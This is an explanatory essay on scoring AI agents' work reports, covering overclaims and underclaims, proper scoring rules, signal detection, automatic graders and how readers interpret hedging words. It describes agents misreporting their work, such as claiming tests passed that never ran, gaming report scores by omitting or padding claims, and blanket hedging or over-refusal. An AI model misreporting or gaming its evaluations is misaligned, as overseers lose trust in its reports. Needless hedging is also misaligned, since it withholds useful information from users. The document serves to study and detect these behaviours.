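The biggest difference is how soon anyone can check a statement. The Canadian forecasts mostly took months to resolve, and Tetlock's earlier research included many that took five years or more. An agent's action claims can be checked immediately, because the log shows whether it ran the tests. A grader can therefore score thousands in a day and penalize needless doubt as easily as false confidence. Outcome claims vary more. The invoicing agent could export a PDF and check the date within minutes, but it might take months of customer use to learn whether the fix works for every old data file. For claims like that, developers, like intelligence agencies, have to judge stated confidence over many cases.

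## Scoring both failures together

A score for reports has to count both overclaims and underclaims, which existing evaluations rarely do. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* notes that studies of how language models express uncertainty have generally examined hedging, stated confidence and abstention separately.

The invoicing example shows how much the choice of score matters. The record supports six of the ten claims in the example. Report A marks all ten as verified, Report B marks none, Report C marks exactly the six supported claims, and Report D marks five, four of which the record supports.

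| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaims | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Underclaims | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Accuracy (share of correct labels) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.70 |
| F1 on the "verified" label | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| True-positive rate minus false-positive rate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Cost, at 3 per overclaim and 1 per underclaim | 12 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

### What simple scores reward

As the earlier penalty calculation showed, counting only overclaims leaves B tied with C.

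Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, found a case of this problem in tests of logical reasoning. They gave four small language models a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion follows and whether its opposite follows. A model that answers yes to both contradicts itself. They added the probabilities of the two yes answers and counted a sum above 1 as a violation. A model that gives both answers a low probability is therefore never counted as violating the rule, even if it reasons badly.

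On 204 problems, Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest average violation, 0.025, so a score based on consistency alone would rank it first. But it answered "true" or "false" on only 7.4% of the problems. It abstained more than 90% of the time whether the right answer was "true", "false" or "uncertain", much as report B's agent hedges regardless of the evidence. A score based only on willingness to commit would rank TinyLlama-1.1B first, because it answered "true" or "false" on 79.4% of the problems. But it had a violation on every problem, and only 34.6% of those answers were right.

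Mohammad and Hasan therefore report accuracy alongside consistency and commitment. Accuracy matters because "uncertain" was the right answer to 62 of the problems, so more commitment isn't always better. Their accuracy figures for Qwen2.5-3B don't match. The breakdown by correct answer implies that it got about 33% of all problems right, while the main results give 38%. The two models differ too much in commitment for this discrepancy to change the ranking.

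F1, a common measure for classifiers, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here precision is the share of "verified" claims that the record supports, and recall is the share of supported claims that the agent marks "verified". A has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 1, while D has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.67. A therefore scores slightly higher than D, even though it has four overclaims and D has one. F1 does not count the three unsupported claims that D correctly marks as unverified.

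This bias toward overclaiming grows when most claims are sound. Suppose the record supported eight claims in ten, about the share in the real reports that Yang and colleagues annotated, and D's agent marked supported and unsupported claims as verified at the same rates as before. Marking every claim as verified would then score higher than D's agent on both F1 (0.89 to 0.77) and accuracy (0.80 to 0.68). *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that assesses damaged buildings from images, warns of the same effect. If a benchmark contains many buildings in the "Red" category, a model that answers "Red" more readily can gain recall, accuracy and F1 without getting better at telling which buildings belong there.

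Subtracting the false-positive rate from the true-positive rate avoids this. The true-positive rate is the share of supported claims that the agent marks verified, and the false-positive rate is the share of unsupported claims that it marks verified. D scores 0.67 − 0.25 = 0.42. A (1 − 1) and B (0 − 0) both score zero, as does any agent that gives every claim the same label.

The drawback is that the effect of each error depends on the mix of supported and unsupported claims. In the invoicing report, an overclaim lowers the score by 1/4 and an underclaim lowers it by 1/6. With eight supported claims and two unsupported ones, an overclaim would lower the score by 1/2 and an underclaim by 1/8.

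A grader can instead set the two penalties directly. Penalties of 3 for an overclaim and 1 for a blanket hedge suit a user who loses 40 minutes to a missed fault and 10 to a recheck, because each point then equals ten minutes beyond what report C would take that user. A user who loses more to a missed fault needs a higher penalty for overclaims, so a developer has to know who will read the reports.

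### Telling a stricter agent from a better one

An agent may overclaim less only because it is stricter, like the intelligence analyst who is reluctant to warn. Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of perception, separates strictness from the ability to recognize weak evidence. It assumes that the agent has some amount of evidence for each claim and writes "verified" when that amount exceeds a threshold. Supported claims have more evidence on average than unsupported ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the group averages in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages.

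Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the true-positive rate, F is the false-positive rate, and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means the agent is cautious. For report D, z(0.67) is 0.43 and z(0.25) is −0.67, which gives a d′ of 1.1 and a c of 0.12.

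The other three reports have rates of exactly 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) handles such rates with a log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total.

| Report | Sensitivity (d′), corrected | Criterion (c), corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | −1.37 |
| B | −0.18 | 1.37 |
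| C | 2.75 | −0.09 |
| D | 0.89 | 0.08 |

A and B both have sensitivities close to zero, but their criteria are opposite. Their sensitivities differ from zero only because the correction affects a group of six claims less than a group of four.

Suppose D's agent makes 1,000 claims, the record supports 600 of them, and the evidence follows bell curves. The first four rows below show the effect of increasingly strict thresholds at a fixed sensitivity of 1.1. The last row raises the sensitivity to 2.

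| Agent | Overclaims | Underclaims | Cost (3 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser than D | 180 | 98 | 638 |
| D | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| Stricter than D | 40 | 342 | 462 |
| Much stricter than D | 4 | 533 | 545 |
| More sensitive | 40 | 142 | 262 |

Some extra strictness is worthwhile because an overclaim carries three times the penalty of an underclaim. But at this sensitivity no threshold brings the total penalty much below 460, and past that point more strictness makes the reports worse. The more sensitive agent makes as few overclaims as the stricter one and 200 fewer underclaims.

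The table also shows a weakness in scoring agents by true-positive rate minus false-positive rate. D scores 0.42 and the much stricter agent scores only 0.10, although both are equally able to distinguish strong evidence from weak.

Dong and colleagues show that models with similar accuracy can make opposite errors. On When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether models call a tool when they should, gemma-2-9b had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. Gemma needs to call the tool more often and Phi less often, so an instruction that helps one would harm the other.

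They also shifted models' criteria by adding a direction to the models' internal activations, without changing the weights. On When2Call, this raised Mistral-24B's rate of tool calls from 37% to 55% but lowered its accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. Across the five models tested this way, the change in accuracy ranged from −3.8 to +0.5 points.

Apparent caution may also be a preference for a particular word. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was wise, then reversed the question, for example by asking whether using it was a mistake. Most models seemed reluctant to act under the original wording. Of the 16 tested with both wordings, four seemed reluctant mainly because they preferred to answer "No". The other 12 remained cautious after the researchers allowed for that preference. An evaluator of work reports could run a similar check by asking an agent to list its verified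 claims in one run and its unverified claims in another.

Instructions seem to affect the criterion more than the sensitivity. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested how well 13 models refused unsafe requests while answering safe ones. All 13 refused more readily under system prompts that emphasized refusing than under prompts that emphasized answering. The effects on sensitivity were smaller and varied between models, and clearer prompts increased refusals without reliably helping models tell unsafe requests from safe ones. An agent told to be careful about its claims might likewise hedge more without judging better. This is only an analogy, since refusing a request is a different task from reporting on work. The study also tested its three proprietary models on only 28 to 30 requests.

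*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that if an agent uses several levels of confidence, each level works as a separate threshold, and that the area under the resulting curve (AUC) measures sensitivity without assuming normal distributions. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen supported claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsupported one, with ties counting as half. A and B score 0.5, C scores 1 and D scores 0.71.

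At an AUC of 0.71, a model can remove most of its errors only by withholding many correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model with this AUC that gave wrong answers 25% of the time. To reduce its errors to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28%. They found AUCs of roughly 0.70 to 0.85 in published work on factual questions. An agent that can consult a log should do better on action claims, but it may not do better on outcome claims.

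Yona and colleagues therefore want developers to publish the whole trade-off curve and show that a new method keeps more correct answers at the same error rate. For work reports, this would mean comparing underclaims between agents that overclaim equally often.

### Scoring confidence as a number

An agent can also state a probability for each claim. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Here the outcome is 1 if the record supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. An agent that gives every claim in the invoicing report a probability of 0.6 scores

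[6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 4 × (0 − 0.6)²] / 10 = 0.24.

If D's agent gives 0.8 to its five verified claims and 0.4 to the other five, it scores

[4 × (1 − 0.8)² + 1 × (0 − 0.8)² + 2 × (1 − 0.4)² + 3 × (0 − 0.4)²] / 10 = 0.20.

Both sets of numbers are perfectly calibrated. The record supports 60% of the claims at 0.6, 80% of those at 0.8 and 40% of those at 0.4. Yona and colleagues also use a constant 0.6 to show that a perfectly calibrated model can have no power to discriminate.

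In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts that reveal this difference:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the parts by comparing three sets of forecasts. The first set contains the agent's own numbers. The recalibrated set groups the claims that the agent gave the same number, and replaces that number with the share of the group that the record supports. The base-rate set gives every claim the same number, the share of all claims that the record supports, which is 0.6 here.

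Reliability is how much worse the agent's numbers score than the recalibrated ones, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution is how much better the recalibrated numbers score than the base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate's own score, 0.24.

| Report | Stated probabilities | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 for all | 0.16 | 0 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.5 for all | 0.01 | 0 | 0.25 |
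| Constant | 0.6 for all | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| C | 1 for six, 0 for four | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| D, calibrated | 0.8 for five, 0.4 for five | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| D, extreme | 1 for five, 0 for five | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The extreme version of D scores worse than a constant 0.6, even though its numbers separate the claims exactly as well as the calibrated version's. Replacing 1 with 0.8 and 0 with 0.4 would calibrate it, just as a formula corrected the Canadian analysts' underconfident forecasts. Recalibration can't improve B by more than 0.01, because B's resolution is zero. A developer who looked only at the total scores, 0.25 for B and 0.30 for the extreme version of D, might choose B, the less informative report.

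Ten claims are too few to trust these numbers, though. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, calculating the parts from a sample overstates how well recalibrated forecasts would do. If an agent picked five of the ten invoicing claims at random and marked them as verified, its resolution would average 0.027, not far below D's 0.04, and it would do at least as well as D about a quarter of the time. If the agent gave each claim a different number, every group would contain a single claim and the resolution would be a perfect 0.24, whatever the numbers were. A grader therefore has to pool claims from many reports and sort them into a few levels of confidence.

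The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that an agent gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. If the agent believes p and states q, its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is lowest when q equals p. With a belief of 0.8, the agent expects 0.16 if it says so, 0.20 if it claims certainty and 0.25 if it retreats to 0.5.

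A rule that used the plain difference instead of its square might look reasonable, but it would lack this property. The agent would expect a score of 0.32 for stating 0.8 and 0.20 for stating 1, so overclaiming would improve its score. Forecasting researchers use "hedging" to mean stating a probability other than the one you believe, and Yates notes in an analysis of the Brier score that proper rules are thought to discourage it.

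Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is −log₂ of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome. A constant 0.6 averages 0.97 bits and the calibrated version of D averages 0.85. These averages equal the uncertainty that labels B and D leave in the information calculation. An agent that gives a false claim a probability of 1 gets an infinite penalty, so in practice a grader needs to cap it. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that proper scores generally split into reliability and resolution terms, as the Brier score does.

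Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that, for a wide class of measures, no score for probability forecasts can be both proper and equitable. A proper score gives the best expected result to forecasters who state their real confidence, while an equitable score gives the same expected result to every constant forecast and to random guessing. The Brier score is proper but not equitable. If 60% of claims are true, a constant forecast of 0.6 scores 0.24 and a constant forecast of 1 scores 0.40, where lower is better. A developer who wants agents to state their real confidence and also wants uninformative reports to tie at zero will need two scores.

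Most agents express confidence in words. *MetaFaith* (2025) describes a score that compares how decisive each assertion sounds, rated from 0 to 1, with the model's confidence in it. The score is 1 minus the average gap between the two, so wording that is too strong or too weak lowers it.

An average score can hide poor hedging if the model is confident about most things. Suppose a model has a confidence of 1 in nine assertions and 0.2 in the tenth, and states all ten without hedging. Its average score is 0.92. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a version of the score that groups assertions by confidence and weights every group equally, which would reduce this model's score to 0.60.

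These scores estimate the model's confidence from how often it contradicts an assertion when it answers again. They don't use the record, so an agent that consistently reported passing tests it had never run could score well. A developer could replace the model's confidence with 1 or 0, depending on whether the record supports the assertion. The developer would then have to square the difference between that value and the confidence the report expresses, because the unsquared difference rewards exaggeration.

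### How an agent could raise its score without reporting better

All of these scores depend on which claims the grader counts, and the agent chooses which claims to include. If the invoicing agent stated claims 1 to 6 and left out the other four, its report would have no overclaims or underclaims and would score as well as C. A report that contained only "I changed the date-reading code" would also get a perfect score. The user wouldn't learn from either report that nobody had exported a PDF or looked at the live service.

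Padding has the opposite effect. If A's agent added ten trivially true statements about its actions, such as "I opened the project folder", its precision would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 even though all four overclaims remained. If D's agent did the same, its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate would rise from 0.42 to 0.63.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, demonstrated this weakness in factual precision, the percentage of a text's claims that a knowledge source supports. A biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by stating ten times that he is human. Models trained to write obvious or repetitive text scored over 80% without conveying any substantial knowledge.

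Their remedy starts with a list of statements that are almost certainly true of any subject, such as "this person exists". A language model estimates how probable each claim in the text is, given that list. Less probable claims get more weight, and nearly certain ones get almost none. The method then picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. In a work report, "I opened the project folder" would count for almost nothing, and "I added three tests" would count once even if the agent also wrote "I added a test".

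The score also depends on how the grader splits the report into claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) applied several splitting methods to the same biographies and got different factual-precision scores. With one method, the original sentences supported only 86% of the claims extracted from them. A grader using such a method could penalize an agent for something it never wrote, so the study recommends discarding extracted claims that the original doesn't support.

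Vague wording is harder to penalize. "Date handling is now much more robust" gives the grader nothing specific to compare with the log, but a user may still take it to mean that exported PDFs are right. A grader may even mistake such language for accuracy. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) tested automatic metrics for this problem by adding phrases without factual content to summaries, including one that asserted that the summary matched its source, and comparing the scores before and after. A developer could test a grader the same way by adding "I have carefully verified all of the above" to reports.

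A grader can prevent several of these tricks by drawing up a list of claims from the task before reading the report. For the invoicing job, the list would include whether the customer's old data file loads and whether exported PDFs show the right date. The grader looks up each answer in the record, then checks whether the report states the point as established, marks it as unverified or leaves it out. Padding and splitting don't raise the score, because extra claims aren't on the list. If the report says only that date handling is robust, the grader counts the PDF date as left out.

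If each omission carries a 1-point penalty, the report that states only claims 1 to 6 gets a penalty of 4, the one-claim report gets 9, and C still gets 0.

OverclaimBench already uses fixed lists of this kind. Smyth and colleagues listed the files and registered the planted defects before running any agent. They confirmed that a model reported each defect when it saw only the relevant files, and stopped reporting it once they removed the defect. These checks make it more likely that a missed defect is due to the agent's review rather than a badly designed question.

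A list made in advance can't cover everything. An agent may make a false claim that nobody anticipated, such as having tested the program on Windows, so the grader still has to check claims outside the list for overclaiming, without giving credit for true ones. Agents can also discover important problems only during the work.

The number of items is also a poor guide to their importance. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes scores that account for importance, and describes earlier methods that give full recall to any text with a preset number of supported facts. Under those methods, six trivial facts could meet a quota of six. The grader's list should therefore give more weight to the live service than to the number of tests added.

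### Three reports on the same work

Yang and colleagues propose a way to test whether a score treats overclaiming and hedging correctly. An evaluator keeps the work and its record fixed and compares an overstated report, a faithful one and an over-hedged one. All three get the same credit for the task, and only their reporting scores should differ. The test includes the over-hedged report because a score that rewards only the absence of false claims favors leaving things out.

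Under this design, the repaired program in the invoicing example earns the same task credit with reports A, B and C, but the reporting penalties are 12, 6 and 0. If a grader gives A more task credit than C, A's confident wording has influenced how it grades the work, as happened with the judges in Advani's study. If it gives B and C the same reporting score, it is not penalizing underclaims. Separate scores also prevent good work from making up for a bad report.

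The proposal is untested, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether training on such feedback would make reports more faithful without reducing task progress. The three versions may also be too easy to tell apart by style. If the over-hedged report is always the one full of "may" and "possibly", a grader can identify it without opening the record.

To test models' decisions about tools, Dong and colleagues showed them a humidifier and a dehumidifier, each in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one, so that the right answer depended on the room as well as the tool. An evaluator of reports could use the same design by pairing each of the sentences "All 48 tests passed" and "I have not verified the tests" with two logs, one in which the tests passed and one in which they never ran. Each sentence would be faithful to one log and unfaithful to the other, so a grader that always preferred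 the cautious sentence, or always the confident one, would be right only half the time.

The design also needs a fourth report that states the supported claims and omits the rest. Without it, a developer wouldn't know whether an agent can raise its score by leaving claims out.

### How accurate an automatic grader can be

Checking every claim by hand is slow, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, an automatic grader that runs on GPT-6 Astra. It reads the report and the preceding log, picks out the claims it can check, and labels each one faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason. Its instructions draw on the kinds of overclaim the team had found in real sessions. They compared it with a baseline in which the same model simply looked for unfaithful claims.

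| Result on 2,356 claims | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Faithful claims not flagged | 97.76% | 95.83% |
| Macro-F1 (average F1 for the two labels) | 93.06% | 80.42% |

FaithDetector caught more overclaims than the baseline and raised fewer false alarms, so its advantage doesn't come only from flagging more readily. By the formulas above, its sensitivity is about 3.1, compared with 2.0 for the baseline. FaithDetector, unlike the baseline, caught an agent's false claim to have built a list with "infinite scroll", when the code loaded each further page only after the user clicked a "Load more" button.

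These figures measure agreement with human annotations, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotations and the detector may share errors. The figures also cover only overclaims, so it is unknown how well FaithDetector recognizes over-hedged reports.

Case n120, the earlier example of an installation command that creates a file of package versions, shows how such a grader could encourage hedging. The annotators and the baseline accepted the agent's claim that the command had created the file, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards.

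Such alarms are uncommon overall, with FaithDetector wrongly flagging 2.2% of faithful claims. At that rate, an agent that is sure of a claim still gains by stating it unless the penalty for an overclaim is more than about 40 times the reward for a correct claim. But the rate may be much higher for certain kinds of claim. If the detector flagged a quarter of sound inferences about routine side effects, the agent would do better to hedge all of them whenever the penalty was more than 3 times the reward. Developers should therefore measure a detector's false alarms separately for each kind of claim before using it as a grader.

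## How strong a caveat should be

Scores like these compare whole reports, but an agent writes one sentence at a time and has to decide how strongly to word each claim. The difference between action claims and outcome claims suggests a procedure:

1. If the log settles the claim, state it flatly, without "should" or "I believe".
2. If the claim is about an outcome, name the check behind it and the conditions of that check.
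3. Name what the check left open if knowing it could change what the reader does next.
4. If some doubt remains that the evidence doesn't already convey, add a probability, as a word or a number.

The stakes determine whether a caveat could change what the reader does. In the invoicing example, a recheck was worthwhile only if the expected loss from accepting a claim was more than 10 minutes. Suppose a caveat would raise the reader's estimate of the chance that a claim is false from 2% to 5%. If a missed fault wastes 40 minutes (L = 40), the expected loss rises from 0.8 to 2 minutes. The reader has no reason to recheck with or without the caveat, so the agent can leave it out. If L is 400, the expected loss rises from 8 to 20 minutes, and the same caveat gives the reader a reason to recheck.

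If the agent doesn't know L, it can keep caveats about anything that is hard to undo, such as deleted data, and leave out those about faults the user would notice and fix immediately.

### Two sentences rewritten

Suppose an agent has repaired a backup script and reports, "Backups now work reliably." Its log shows that it ran the script once by hand on a test database and the script wrote a 2 GB file without errors. The agent can say without a caveat that it ran the script. But one run is too little evidence for "reliably", so it should describe the run instead.

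That run did not test whether the data can be restored from the file, whether the script starts by itself at night, or whether it works on other operating systems. The user needs to know about the first two, because otherwise they may discover a problem only after losing data. The agent can leave out the third if the company has just one kind of server. It would then report, "I ran the new script once by hand on the test database, and it wrote a 2 GB file without errors. I have not restored from that file or seen the nightly run."

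The same procedure works on an over-hedged sentence, such as "The search page should hopefully load somewhat faster now, although results may vary." Suppose the agent timed 50 page loads before its change and 50 after, using a test database much smaller than the live one. The sentence becomes: "The search page now loads in 0.8 seconds instead of 2.4 (median of 50 loads, 10,000 test records). I have not timed it on the live database, which has two million." The rewrite is firmer about what the agent measured, and it replaces "results may vary" with the one condition likely to matter, the size of the database.

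Most of this procedure rests on argument rather than direct evidence. The reason to state claims about actions flatly is that a log can settle them. The reason to leave out useless caveats comes from weighing their benefits against their drawbacks, and research on warnings that readers ignore supports it only indirectly. Yang and colleagues' faithful version of the OpenCode report includes a sentence that identifies the check and what it missed, but this example doesn't show that users act better after reading such a sentence. The direct evidence is about words such as "likely" and "possibly", and it supports leaving those words until last.

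### What readers take "likely" to mean

In 1951 a US intelligence estimate said there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had worked on the estimate, meant about a 65% chance. A State Department official had taken it to mean a much lower chance. Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

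Kent told this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), where he proposed fixed probability ranges for a few phrases. US intelligence agencies now use a finer scale from Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015).

| Kent's phrase | Kent's range | Phrase in the US standard | Range in the US standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Probable | 63–87% | Very likely | 80–95% |
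| | | Likely | 55–80% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Probably not | 20–40% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| | | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgment, and it tells analysts not to combine the two in one sentence. An agent could likewise write "The fix probably works" to give the likelihood, then add "I only had one log file to go on" to show how easily that estimate could change.

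Even a reader who knows the scale may not be able to tell from the agent's wording whether to recheck a claim. With L at 40, the reader should recheck any claim that is less than 75% likely to be true. "Likely" covers 55–80%, so it can describe both a claim at 60%, which the reader should recheck because the expected loss is 16 minutes, and one at 78%, which the reader should accept because the expected loss is under 9.

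Most readers don't know the scale that defines a report's probability words. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested how the public interprets these words in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines each one. Readers placed the words closer to 50% than the definitions do, and their interpretations varied widely. Printing the numbers next to the words brought readers' interpretations closer to the definitions and to each other.

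Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected ratings on a much larger scale, 50,000 in total. They had four language models answer 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, from high confidence to a refusal to answer. They sampled 10,000 of the resulting sentences, and five online workers rated each one from 0 to 100.

To filter the ratings, they first calculated the average and standard deviation at each level, using only ratings from workers who always gave refusals a zero, as instructed. They then discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from the average, which left 12,762. The final dataset contains the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings.

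This filter makes readers look more alike than they are. On a bell curve, about 68% of ratings fall within one standard deviation of the average, but only 26% of these ratings did. Many workers must have rated carelessly or understood the sentences differently, and the filtered data can't show which. Tao and colleagues write that a reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% or 70%. The dataset is therefore useful for estimating how a typical reader understands a hedge, but not for measuring how much readers disagree.

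### Hedges in other languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether the same person treats a hedge differently in another language. They first had three models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages, with an expression of certainty or doubt in each answer. When GPT-4o expressed strong certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 15–18% in French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. It also hedged more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions were weak ones such as "I think".

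They then recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on strongly worded answers | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
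| GPT-4o wrong when strongly worded | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Product of the two | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

Rathi and colleagues use the product to estimate how often a person would rely on a wrong answer that GPT-4o had worded strongly. Participants relied on Japanese answers more than English ones, whether or not the answers were hedged. The extra hedges in Japanese therefore gave less protection than an English speaker would expect.

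The product is valid only if people rely on right and wrong answers equally often. The experiment ensured this by never showing participants the answers. A developer reading a work report can often spot something implausible, so the percentages may not apply there.

In English, people relied on answers with no marker of confidence even more than on strongly worded ones. So deleting "definitely" doesn't make an agent's overclaim safer, since readers may trust the plain sentence at least as much. This is also a reason for the agent to make unqualified statements only about what it can establish from its log.

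### Whether models choose the right word

A shared scale also works only if the writer can use it accurately. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* tested nine models on predictions with preset probabilities. The models saw 100 sampled values for each prediction and had to describe its likelihood with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 chose phrases whose standard meanings were within 8 percentage points of the true probability on average. Most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points.

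The models also had to choose a phrase for how uncertain the prediction itself was, based on how widely the values were spread. On a score from 0 to 1 for putting these phrases in the right order, no model got above 0.40. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, compared with 0.96 for likelihood. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the spread, which resembles blanket hedging. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* also reports a score of 0.57 for GPT-5.4 under a different scoring method, so the exact figure depends on how the researchers define uncertainty. Giving the models the summary statistics did not help, which suggests that they struggle with choosing words rather than with the arithmetic.

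### Matching hedges to the model's own confidence

In these tests, the model receives a probability and only has to put it into words. An agent writing a report usually has no such number, so some researchers compare its hedges with how confident the underlying model seems to be. They call a close match "faithful calibration".

*MetaFaith* is the largest test of this kind, with 16 models and 10 sets of questions on subjects from general knowledge to mathematics. It uses the score described earlier, which is 1 minus the average gap between how decisive an assertion sounds and how confident the model is in it. Every level of confidence counts equally in the score. The researchers estimated confidence by comparing each assertion with 20 extra answers to the same question.

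Without any instruction to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. They often wrote in a fully decisive tone even when their confidence was very low. With the best of four simple instructions for each set of questions, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. The wording of the instruction made little difference.

The MetaFaith method uses longer instructions that tell the model it is good at judging its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. These instructions raised GPT-4o-mini's score on one set of factual questions from 0.57 to 0.75, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.60 to about 0.73. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple instruction 83% of the time.

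Under this formula, a model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1. Its gap ranges from 0 when it is certain to 1 when it has no confidence, averaging 0.5, so it scores 0.5. A model that gives every answer the same middling hedge has a decisiveness of 0.5. Its gap is never more than 0.5 and averages 0.25, so it scores 0.75. Blanket hedging could therefore match the best results above. The human preference is some evidence that the improvement is real, but the score alone can't establish it. A developer would also need to check that decisiveness rises and falls with confidence.

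### Whether hedges are consistent on the model's own terms

A model's hedges might follow a consistent rule even if people misread them. If it always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, a user could learn what its "perhaps" meant. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for such rules in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence across the sentences where it used that hedge, and they treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category.

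These averages worked fairly well on new questions of the same kind, where they differed from the model's actual confidence by 0.08 to 0.16. On other kinds of question, the difference was 0.12 to 0.29. A user who has learned what an agent's "probably" means in bug reports might therefore misread it in a security review.

The hedges also had very similar meanings. Liu and Cohan divided the standard deviation of each model's averages by their mean and got values between 0.08 and 0.29. At a value of 0.2 and a mean confidence of 0.7, for example, the typical hedge would be only 0.14 from the mean. The models' confidence in individual answers ranged from 0 to 1, varying much more than their hedges conveyed.

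Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across sets of questions, but much of this agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan removed the sentences without a hedge, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it did not fall for every model. For many current models, the presence of a hedge may therefore be more informative than the choice between "probably" and "possibly". If so, using only two labels, such as "verified" and "unverified", would lose little information.

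### Why the results conflict

*MetaFaith* and the study by Tao and colleagues seem to disagree about whether a simple instruction is enough. Tao and colleagues found that models told to hedge when uncertain could produce hedges about as informative as more resource-intensive measures of confidence. With this instruction, the average gap between Claude Sonnet 4's expressed confidence and its accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and its AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.82. GPT-5 barely changed, with a gap of 0.47 both with and without the instruction.

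Tao and colleagues compare a model's hedges with whether its answer is correct, while *MetaFaith* compares them with how consistently the model gives that answer. If a model gives the same wrong date 20 times out of 20, an unhedged statement of that date matches the model's confidence perfectly but is false. Tao and colleagues also count a refusal to answer as zero confidence when they calculate the AUC, so a model can improve its AUC by refusing more often, without hedging any better. The two studies also tested mostly different models.

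They also convert words into numbers differently. Tao and colleagues trained a small model on human ratings, and it typically missed the average rating by about 7 points out of 100. GPT-5 missed by about 17 points with an earlier prompt for judging decisiveness. The judge in *MetaFaith* had a better prompt, but its ratings still correlated with people's at only about 0.67. Some of the mismatch *MetaFaith* found may therefore be the judge's error.

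Studies also disagree about whether a model's wording can match both its own confidence and the truth. In *MetaFaith*, two of three existing methods for bringing confidence into line with accuracy cut the score for matching the model's own confidence from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.10 and 0.29. Liu and Cohan are more optimistic, because the confidence behind a hedge had a correlation of 0.6 or more with accuracy in eight of their 13 models.

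But that correlation is across whole sets of questions. It shows that the models are more confident on easier tasks, not that they can identify the weak answers within a task. The MetaFaith experiment changed how models answered individual questions, so both results can be true.

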